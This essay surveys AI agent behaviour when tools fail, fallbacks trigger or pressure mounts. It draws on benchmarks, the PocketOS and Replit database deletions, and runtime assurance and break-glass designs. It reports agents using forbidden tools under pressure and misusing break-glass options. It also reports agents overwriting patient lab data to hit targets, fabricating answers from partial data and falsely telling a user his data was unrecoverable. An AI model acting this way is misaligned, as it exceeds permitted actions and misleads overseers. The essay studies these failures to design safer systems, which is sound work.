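| Have a second model review each call | 7 | 9 |
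| Remember each denied effect and refuse it from then on | 0 | 81 |
| Remove advice from denials and remember denied effects | 0 | 82 |

Removing advice from denials is the easiest of these to implement and barely reduces recovery. It lowers violations to about the level the agents showed with no advice, which is good evidence that the advice caused most of them. The remaining 18 percent came from agents that thought of another route themselves.

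Instructions and labels worked on some models but not others. GPT-4o mini carried out 85 percent of the denied high-risk actions despite an explicit rule against it. The reviewing model, by contrast, blocked too much. It stopped 90 percent of the calls it saw after a denial, but also 88 percent of those it saw after a fault, even though its instructions allowed calls after a fault. It received the same ambiguous text as the agent and defaulted to blocking.

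Only the memory of denied effects brought violations to zero. As with ARGUS, this follows from the design, because the host refuses any later call that would produce the denied result. A more useful finding is that the memory never blocked a call in 516 runs with a genuine fault. Removing the advice as well could not reduce violations further, but it cut the share of denial runs in which the memory had to block a call from 61 to 15 percent. This matters because in practice a memory will sometimes fail to recognise an effect, whereas in the experiment the researchers had defined each effect precisely in advance.

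The outcome of the test with real software depended heavily on that definition. When the rule covered only one tool, the forbidden result was still possible, and two other models produced it in 21 of 40 runs without ever being denied. When the researchers rewrote the rule to cover every tool that could write to the folder, the result did not occur in any of the 60 denial runs.

The memory enforces a prohibition that the host has already stated, while ARGUS requires evidence before an action that is permitted in principle. An agent that handles customer data would need both. When a required scanner fails, a gate like ARGUS blocks the action until the agent finds another way to meet the requirement, which is why GPT-4o mini finished so few tasks when the gate only blocked. The memory, by contrast, has nothing to enforce after an ordinary fault, so it barely affects recovery.

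### Substitutes that do more damage

Even when an action fails because of a fault rather than a policy, the agent's substitute may do something the original action would not have done. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this risky fallback in *Recovery Gone Too Far*. For example, when an update to shared code fails, a programmer's agent might force its version onto the shared copy. That would erase any work a colleague had added in the meantime, and the error message does not show what was added. According to Lian and colleagues' summary of the study, agents overstepped in this way in 23 to 97 percent of its risky scenarios. The researchers chose those scenarios because a substitute could do harm, so the figures do not show how often agents meet such situations in practice.

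Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that blocks the substitute call once. This may be enough for an agent that overlooked the danger, but an agent that judged the substitute acceptable could call it again. A check on the call's effect, such as refusing any update that would delete another person's work, does not depend on the agent reconsidering.

### Losing the user's conditions

An agent can also discard what the user asked for while recovering from a failure. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help simulated users find food, housing and other social services in Indiana, using a database of 3,971 real services. In half of the 240 conversations, nothing matched the user's first request. The agent then had to ask which condition the user could relax, change only that one and search again. For example, a user might accept a different day but still need a service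 that doesn't require an identity document.

All seven models did worse in these conversations. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the right services in 85 percent of the direct cases and 38 percent of those that needed a fallback. GPT-5.4 had the smallest drop, from 73 to 56 percent. Some agents stopped when the search came back empty, some relaxed the search too much, and some left out conditions the user had already given.

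Qwen3.6-35B-A3B searched with exactly the right conditions in 41 percent of the direct cases but only 7 percent of the fallback ones. Many of its correct recommendations therefore came from faulty searches, which the final choices alone don't show. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, since a fallback conversation has more steps where the model can make a mistake. But a faulty search may send the user to a food bank that will turn them away. An agent could keep the user's conditions in a separate list and change an entry only when the user agrees, which is similar to how ARGUS treats a required scan.

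### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account is in the AI Incident Database, the agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, also erased the backups.

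A credential mismatch could be a fault or a denial, but deleting the volume was wrong in either case. If the credentials had expired, the agent needed new ones, and if someone had withheld them on purpose, it needed to stop. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirmed that the deletion request was properly authenticated and that the company's system carried it out as it would have for a person. Railway later recovered the data.

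The protection that failed here was the provider's. Railway delayed deletions so that customers could undo them, but not when the request came from a program. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), those deletions took effect immediately and could not be reversed, and Railway fixed the problem that week. The delay now applies however a deletion is requested.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not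 restore the data, but he then restored it.

If the empty results did prompt the agent to act, it treated a possibly harmless condition as an emergency. The freeze did not stop the agent because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live system. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and starting work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Delays and restorations work for deletions because a copy of the data survives. They would not help after an unscanned upload, since nobody can recall a file once a stranger has downloaded it.

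## Pressure, haste and unchecked information

An agent can come under pressure, although it cannot be startled as the pilots of flight 447 were. A user can tell it that a deadline is near. The software that runs it can cut the number of steps it may take or the time it may spend reasoning. The permitted method can also keep failing until only a forbidden one would finish the task.

Real emergencies and experiments often combine all three, but the remedies differ. Developers can keep urgent messages away from an agent or give it a larger budget. If the permitted method doesn't work, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop.

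A deadline stated in words also has a different effect from an actual shortage of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated under time limits. They closed the fewest deals when they were told the limit only once, more when every turn showed the time left, and the most when every turn carried an urgent reminder with no numbers. The models responded more to urgent wording than to the time left, so a test that uses urgent messages may not reliably show what an agent does when time actually runs short.

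### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 979 scenarios about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and agents that copy or protect themselves. Each scenario had a permitted tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the service was at fault, not its own call. All the tools were simulated.

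Each run began with up to 12 turns without pressure. If the agent did not use the forbidden tool, it then received up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, each followed by up to 12 more turns. All the messages in a run applied the same one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to replace the agent, or weaker oversight. Combining the scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders changed from automated systems to senior executives.

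On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end of the highest pressure level. Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, a summary from the data company Scale AI, attribute the increase to stress. But the 46.9 percent figure counts any use during the whole run, which lasted up to 13 rounds instead of one, and the permitted tool had often failed several times by the end.

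Some increase would occur even if the messages had no effect. If an agent has the same chance p of using the forbidden tool in every round, its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^13

The table compares this with the measured results.

| Model | First round, no pressure (%) | By the end, measured (%) | By the end, if the chance per round never changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
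| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | over 99 |

The last column shows the most misuse that repetition alone could produce. Repetition would normally produce less, because some scenarios lead to misuse more often than others, and a model that avoids misuse once will probably avoid it again. Gemini 2.0 Flash far exceeded this limit, which means that its chance of misuse rose during the run. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the extra rounds could account for the whole increase.

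Even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, either the pressure messages or the repeated errors could be the cause. More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. However, GPT-4o gave up in about half of the rounds, and each new message sent it back to the task. A neutral message might also have sent it back. The experiment needed a control group with the same errors and number of rounds, but no threats or deadlines.

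Misuse usually started early, so extreme deadlines can't explain most of it. In runs that ended with the forbidden tool, agents switched to it at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12, after about three attempts with the permitted tool. All six kinds of pressure raised misuse, so the effect is not specific to time. The time pressure was only text, since an agent told it had an hour left had as many turns as one told it had six months.

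Misuse also rose when Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences. By the end, average misuse was 64.2 percent instead of 46.9 percent, and for OpenAI's o4-mini it was 59.3 percent instead of 15.8 percent. When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

### Telling an agent to keep going

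*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder pressure, an instruction not to stop. It tested 12 open models on 97 office assignments that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. Nobody was available to sign, so the right response was to do the permitted part and report the rest.

Each agent attempted the assignments with and without this pressure, which consisted of instructions to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. The pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user had stated the same rule in the request. The rule's location therefore affected the violation rate more than the pressure did.

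Unlike PropensityBench, this experiment included control runs in which the agent received an automatic notice whenever it stopped, with no instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations in these runs did not differ significantly from those in runs without pressure. Half of the runs that broke a rule only under pressure also did so before any reminder arrived. An extra chance to act therefore seems to matter less than being told to finish, at least for these models.

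Agents most often broke rules by misusing an emergency mode. Many of the simulated tools had an option to skip approval, with names such as "break-glass". Under the documented rules, it was only for conditions that the task did not meet. In 52 of 178 violations that a language model classified, the agent took this kind of route after the normal one was blocked. One agent noted that the exception was for payments a bank had returned, then used it to release a payment that was missing a signature.

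### Targets that honest work would miss

An agent can break rules even when every tool works, if an honest result would miss its target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' records as data entry errors and overwrote their laboratory results.

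Each scenario has a mandated version, which requires the result ("we must ensure" that 50 patients are invited), and an incentivised version, which only makes it attractive. The latest edition covers 12 models, most from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 44 percent and Grok 4.20 in 63 percent.

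Demanding the result raised the violation rate only modestly. In the 473 pairs where both versions ran properly, agents committed violations in 34 percent of mandated runs and 29 percent of incentivised ones. GPT-5.5 committed violations slightly more often when nobody demanded the result.

Newer models were not reliably safer. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors and found that violation rates fell in five families and rose in four. The only changes too large to attribute to chance were increases, from 6 to 21 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40 to 63 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

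Claude Opus 4.7's result shows that a model can score very well under this kind of pressure, but the test covered only 40 situations, so the model's true failure rate could still be almost 9 percent. Newer models have done worse in other tests. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22 to 24 percent of their runs.

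Small changes in setting also had large effects in ODCV-Bench. In two scenarios the agent had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then write a report. Models manipulated the data in 67 percent of runs when the report was for a journal, but in less than 5 percent when it was for a government grant. Li and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to estimate how often agents misbehave in deployment. The same warning applies to simulated deadlines, because a model may take more care when the stakes are real, or it may face stronger incentives than any test message can create.

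### When thinking takes real time

In all of these tests, the environment paused while the agent reasoned. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight current models navigate simulated streets with moving pedestrians and cars. On the hardest setting, agents had 3.3 collisions per trip when the simulation paused while they reasoned, and 40.7 when it kept running.

Giving the models more reasoning effort raised this to 62.0. Collisions while the agent was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the extra reasoning may have improved its choices a little. But collisions while it was still deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable's response time rose from 6 seconds at medium effort to 52 seconds at higher effort, and each decision took it only 19 centimetres further along the route.

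Most of these collisions happened while the agent was standing still. Real pedestrians would often walk around it, so the counts probably overstate the danger of a slow robot on a pavement. But a car that needs 52 seconds to decide whether to brake would be dangerous however good its decisions were.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) cites research in which models under time pressure stopped reasoning early and gave wrong answers. How long an agent should think therefore depends on both the risk of such errors and the consequences of delay.

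### Accepting bad data

Reasoning also gives an agent a chance to notice that something is wrong with its information. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University made tools fail in nine ways while four agents worked on 30 tasks, and compared the agents' answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs, the agents confidently gave a false answer 6 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

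Agents gave false answers most often when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data. They did so in 38 percent of those runs, compared with 15 percent when they were denied permission and 13 percent when they were asked for credentials. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

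A further experiment kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only the tool's reply. Agents gave false answers in 35 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16 percent when it explicitly refused the call. This is good evidence that the content of the reply affects how often agents answer falsely. Partial data gives the agent numbers to work with and no error message to indicate a problem.

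Repeated failure did not make these agents less honest. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for those that retried at most once. Part of the gap exists because agents retry refusals more often, and a refusal is hard to mistake for data. Unlike those in PropensityBench, the tasks also included no forbidden tool that could complete them.

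The researchers then removed the written reasoning, so that the agents acted directly. False answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5 percent. The reasoning had helped agents recognise and admit that they did not have the right answer, but had not helped them recover it. With partial data, removing the reasoning raised false answers from 38 to 52 percent.

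Telling agents to be honest helped only when the fault was visible to them. An instruction never to invent data reduced the overall rate of false answers to 13.7 percent, but did not help when the data was partial. Adding a second model to supervise the agent lowered the overall rate to 10.8 percent, but the rate with partial data was still 32 percent. The supervisor began checking an agent's steps only after an error message, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. A tool that reported how many rows it should have returned would make this fault visible, in keeping with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

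### Finding reasons to break a rule

Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that stronger reasoning makes agents more likely to abandon rules under pressure, because it helps them construct justifications. This seems to contradict the Carnegie Mellon result. In one of their examples, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. Without urgent messages, the agent explains that no permitted route exists, but with them it books a flight as an exception.

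One study tested five models under low and high pressure. As pressure rose, GPT-4o's rule-following score fell from 0.71 to 0.55, while its task success rose from 0.61 to 0.69. It also had the highest rationalisation score, which measured how far a model's written reasoning argued for overriding the rules. Qwen3-8B had the lowest, and its violations looked more like forgetting the rules.

This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. The stronger models started with higher scores, so they had further to fall, and they differ from the weaker ones in much more than reasoning. Even under high pressure, GPT-4o followed the rules better than any of the other models, and Qwen3-8B scored only 0.32. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o with and without an instruction to criticise its own plan before acting. Under high pressure, it scored 0.529 with the instruction and 0.545 without it.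 That difference is too small to show that reflection is harmful, but it suggests that reflection wasn't much of a safeguard.

Jiang and Tang also tried keeping the pressure out of the agent's planning. One call to the model condensed the user's messages and the error logs into a neutral summary, and a second call planned from the summary alone. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.47 to 0.56 but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. Urgent wording and piled-up errors may therefore explain much of Gemini's decline but little of GPT-4o's.

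### How reasoning can do both

The two findings are compatible because an agent has to do two things to act safely. It has to notice the problem, and it then has to let the problem change what it does. Let s be the chance that it notices, and v the chance that it goes ahead anyway after noticing. If it always goes ahead when it has noticed nothing, the chance that it acts safely is

s·(1 − v)

Suppose more reasoning raises s, an agent's chance of spotting a truncated table, from 0.5 to 0.8, while v stays at 0.1. The agent's chance of acting safely rises from 45 to 72 percent. If the problem is instead a rule in the agent's instructions, s is already 1. Suppose more reasoning then helps the agent find excuses and raises v from 0.3 to 0.4. Its chance of acting safely falls from 70 to 60 percent.

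Other evidence also suggests that reasoning helps models notice problems. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models recognise a harmful request that they have to piece together from a long text. The model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27 percent of the time with low reasoning effort and 80 percent with high effort.

Agents that break a rule under pressure have usually noticed the rule first. In 87 of 98 sampled document-rule violations in Unfinished-Bench, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. In ODCV-Bench, models that later judged their own serious violations called 83 percent of them unethical. More reasoning can't improve s much in such cases, so its effect depends on v. *Risky-Bench* (2026) similarly found that the effect of reasoning on some attacks depends on whether a model uses the reasoning to question incoming information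 or to justify acting on it.

It is less clear that reasoning raises v, because the model may choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how four open models decide whether to refuse a request. They could predict the decision fairly well from the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning, and the decision rarely changed after the first fifth of that reasoning. Turning reasoning on made some models refuse too little and another refuse too much, and improved none of them on both counts. The study used single requests, though, whereas an agent receives new information throughout a task.

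An experiment could separate noticing from choosing by varying three things in the same model. Suppose an agent has to total a sales table and file a report, a rule forbids filing totals from incomplete data, and the table is always truncated. The tool announces the truncation in half of the runs. In half of each group, the user accepts a note that the data is incomplete, and in the other half the user insists on a total. The researchers run each combination with no reasoning, a little and a lot, but keep the number of turns and attempts the same. Just before the agent files, they ask a separate copy of it, with the same history, whether the data is complete. The answers estimate s without disturbing the run.

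If reasoning mainly helps the agent notice problems, it should prevent the most false totals where the truncation is unannounced and the user accepts a note. If Jiang and Tang are right, reasoning should produce more false totals where the truncation is announced and the user insists. The researchers could then pause the agent's reasoning just after it acknowledges the truncation, make the agent act at once in half of the runs and let it keep reasoning in the rest. If the agent files more false totals after reasoning further, the reasoning is helping to cause the violations. If the rates are the same, the agent probably made its choice before it wrote the justification.

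## Writing the rules for a fallback: limits, permissions and exits

An agent that has to work out what it may do during a failure can reason its way to an exception to its rules. Its designers can decide most of what it may do in advance. A complete specification states what triggers the fallback mode, which actions it permits, which protections always apply, how long it may last, whom the agent must tell and what returns the agent to normal operation. The table shows an example for an agent that must scan a report before uploading it but whose scanning service has stopped responding.

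| Part | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Three calls to the scanner time out within five minutes; a refusal does not count |
| Permitted actions | Try the second approved scanner, save the report as a draft, or message the user |
| Protections that never lapse | No file leaves the company until a scanner has passed its current contents |
| Time limit | One hour, after which the agent stops and leaves the draft where it is |
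| People to tell | The user immediately, and the security team if both scanners fail |
| Return to normal | The first scanner passes a harmless test file and catches one with planted customer data |

The rules should list the permitted actions and forbid all others. If they only name forbidden actions, the agent can find a route that nobody thought to forbid, such as the public code-sharing site where Claude tried to publish a report after an internal upload failed.

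A time limit on a fallback needs a rule for what the agent does when time runs out. An agent with an unsent draft can stop, but a drone that has hovered for its permitted ten minutes is still in the air, so its limit has to leave enough battery to land.

The exit condition needs as much care as the trigger. A scanner that has just restarted may have lost its list of sensitive terms, and would then respond promptly but let everything through, so the last row requires it to catch something before the fallback ends.

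Two fallback modes can also start at once. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One existing design deals with the more critical danger first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while it climbs. That is usually the right order, but somebody has to choose it beforehand.

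### Acting only while the backup still works

For machines, engineers can derive the trigger from what the fallback is able to do. A main controller runs the machine, perhaps very well, but nobody can fully verify its behavior. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor lets the main controller act only while the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the version with a hard switch between two controllers is the Simplex architecture.

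The monitor must check whether harm can still be avoided, not just whether it has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can now prevent the crash. The *recoverable set* contains only the states from which the backup controller, starting now, can avoid harm indefinitely.

Let x be the current state, u the action the main controller proposes, and R the recoverable set. At each step, the monitor

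1. predicts the state x' that would follow from doing u in state x;
2. lets the main controller do u if x' is in R;
3. otherwise hands control to the backup.

A system that starts inside R and follows this rule stays there. Either the main controller's action leads to another state in R, or the backup takes over, and the backup can always keep the system in R because of how R is defined. This holds for any main controller, including a neural network or an unconscious pilot.

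Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its backup controller brakes. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. At speed v, with delay t and braking b, the robot needs

v·t + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m

to stop. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance at which the robot has at least that much room. At 4 m/s it needs 5.2 m, more than three times as far.

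Because the monitor checks the next state, it has to step in slightly before the 1.6 m mark. If it checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 m between checks, so the robot may hold its speed only while the wall is at least 1.8 m away. To speed up to 2.1 m/s during that tenth of a second, the robot would need about 1.94 m. At 1.9 m from the wall, the monitor would let the robot continue but not accelerate.

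The calculation relies on estimates of the delay and the braking. The next table shows what happens if the robot orders the brakes on at 1.6 m and either estimate is wrong.

| Actual conditions | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Slow computer | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Wet floor | 0.3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
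| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

On the wet floor, the robot hits the wall at 70 percent of its original speed even though the monitor has followed its rule. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real machine differs significantly from the model.

Designing for the worst row prevents these collisions, but on a dry floor the robot would stop 1.4 m short of every wall, which might make it useless in a crowded storeroom. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover almost 2 m in the 1.3 seconds the robot needs to stop, so it would have to brake when they are about 3.6 m apart.

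For more complicated machines, nobody can write R as a short formula. The computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a safe state. For a car, that state might be standing still, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so engineers may choose a circle it can fly indefinitely. Longer simulations cover more situations but are less accurate.

The backup doesn't have to be simple if something can check its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed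 the check.

Other designs adjust the main controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex over these designs when computing power and time are limited, partly because they have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. It also faults them for chatter (rapid switching back and forth), whereas Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with Simplex and regard these designs as the solution.

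The exit rule affects how much a Simplex system chatters. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger clears, so the robot might brake, regain its margin, speed up and brake again. A *latched* system keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval. Latching stops the chatter but can keep the system in the worse mode after the fault has gone, as it kept flight 447 in alternate law.

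Most of these monitors check only for immediate accidents. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they do not check whether the rest of the mission can still be completed after a command, within limits such as the remaining budget. A drone flying out to sea could pass every collision check and still end up with too little battery to reach land.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

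In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues' account of the incident.

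The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, and its figures may be more recent. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

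The Air Force Research Laboratory says that 75 percent of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. These are the developers' own numbers, and a count of saves doesn't include false activations or crashes the system failed to prevent.

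The saves are more convincing than most claims of averted accidents, because the system waits so long that a pilot who hasn't yet pulled up probably wasn't going to. Its designers aimed for it to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in that time. The 1.5-second figure comes from a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and started to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort.

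### How far the narrow design explains the record

Auto GCAS applies the Simplex rule with the pilot as the main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and takes over when that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain. It doesn't have to diagnose why the aircraft is diving, because a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target needs the same response. It therefore avoids the kind of misdiagnosis that made the Cruise car pull over.

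The F-16 version always makes the same manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots know it from their training. One manoeuvre is enough partly because a fighter can climb steeply. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft may choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine.

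The system is also designed not to act in many difficult situations. Its requirements rank doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, also says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Part of its good record therefore comes from excluding hard cases, and it does not help a pilot who misjudges a landing.

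But narrowness cannot fully explain Auto GCAS's record. The stall protection that put Qantas flight 72 into a dive also had a narrow trigger and a simple response, and could override the pilot. It failed because it acted on false data. Auto GCAS could fail the same way: a faulty navigation unit might make it roll upside down and pull into the ground. Separate monitors are supposed to detect such faults and keep it from activating. Pilots can also interrupt the manoeuvre, whereas the Qantas captain at first could not. Good checks on the data are probably as important as the narrow trigger. The record cannot prove this, because faults like the Qantas one are so rare that F-16s have probably not flown enough since 2014 to encounter one.

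The system also works only if pilots leave it on. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. For low flying, they can select a mode with smaller safety margins instead of switching the system off.

Garmin's Autoland has much wider authority and a much shorter record. If the pilot of a small aircraft becomes incapacitated, Autoland picks an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. It can start automatically or when a passenger presses a button. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real activation on record. *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (AIAA, 2026) notes that it happened in Colorado after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure. The landing succeeded, but certification tests are better evidence for now, because even a system that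 failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first activation.

### Break-glass access

Some emergencies call for wider permissions rather than another manoeuvre. For example, a doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who never consented to share them. Break-glass access grants such permissions and is named after alarms behind a glass pane, which anyone can use but not without being noticed. The rules must specify who may declare an emergency, how much access this grants and when that access ends.

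If an exception to normal permissions is too easy to use, people may come to use it routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that hospital staff used the exception too often for it to count as one, and that the log was too large and the recorded reasons too uninformative for anyone to audit it for misuse. Most staff may well have had good reasons, if the normal permissions were too narrow for their work. But once the exception is routine, a review cannot separate the few abuses from the legitimate uses.

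*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes requiring evidence of the emergency. A clinician submits a biometric identification of the patient together with measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The software infers the patient's condition and releases only the relevant records, so the clinician does not choose which ones to open. In simulations with synthetic records, this withheld most of the irrelevant material. The design would work less well for a patient who has just swallowed poison and still has normal readings than for one in shock.

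*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) links the length of an override of automated city systems, such as traffic signals and power grids, to who orders it. An engineer on duty may stop the automation for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when measures such as accessibility cross an agreed threshold. A civic board may suspend it for up to 30 days, but must give public notice and require a plan to fix the problem. The person who can act fastest gets the shortest override, which limits the damage from a hasty decision.

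Each override also switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested. In a simulated power shortage, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost electricity at 5.61 times the rate of other customers under the normal controller, but at 0.69 times the rate under the fallback. The total cut was the same in both cases. The normal controller was built to neglect these customers, so the result mainly shows that such a fallback can work.

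In Unfinished-Bench, agents often used options labelled "break-glass" when the documented conditions did not apply, which gives designers a further reason to keep emergency permissions out of agents' reach. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent has no credentials that could change a live system. The agent proposes an action, a separate layer approves or rejects it, and a program called a broker checks that the approval is still valid. The broker then obtains credentials limited to that action and carries it out. The credentials expire after 60 seconds on one platform and after 15 minutes, the minimum allowed, on another.

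In an emergency, a human operator can sign an override. The broker verifies the signature, confirms that the emergency policy allows the action, raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. The agent can never use this route. The broker blocks everything within about five seconds if it loses contact with the service that cancels approvals. However, a broker outage stops every agent, possibly when a repair is urgent.

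The design would have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a stray credential to delete the company's database. It would not have helped if the approving layer had accepted the deletion, because the broker checks only that an action matches its approval.

### Acting alone when delay would kill

If Auto GCAS had needed the student's permission over Arizona, the student would have died. The same argument applies to a hospital agent that detects that a patient on an opioid pump has stopped breathing. Brain damage can begin within minutes, and if the agent can only send messages and no nurse answers in time, the patient will die. A rule against acting alone also causes deaths, which are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary medical ones.

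This is a good argument for approving particular actions in advance, but a much weaker one for giving the agent a general power to act in emergencies. Doctors can decide beforehand that the agent may stop an opioid pump when a patient stops breathing, but they would not let it stop every pump, since some deliver drugs that keep a patient's blood pressure up. Auto GCAS works this way, acting without asking but taking an action that people chose years earlier.

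A general power also depends on the agent's own judgement that there is an emergency, so anyone who can describe one convincingly can unlock the extra permissions. Auto GCAS relies on measurements of the aircraft's motion and a terrain map, which are much harder to fake than an urgent email. If a thousand hospitals run the same agent, it may make the same mistake at all of them.

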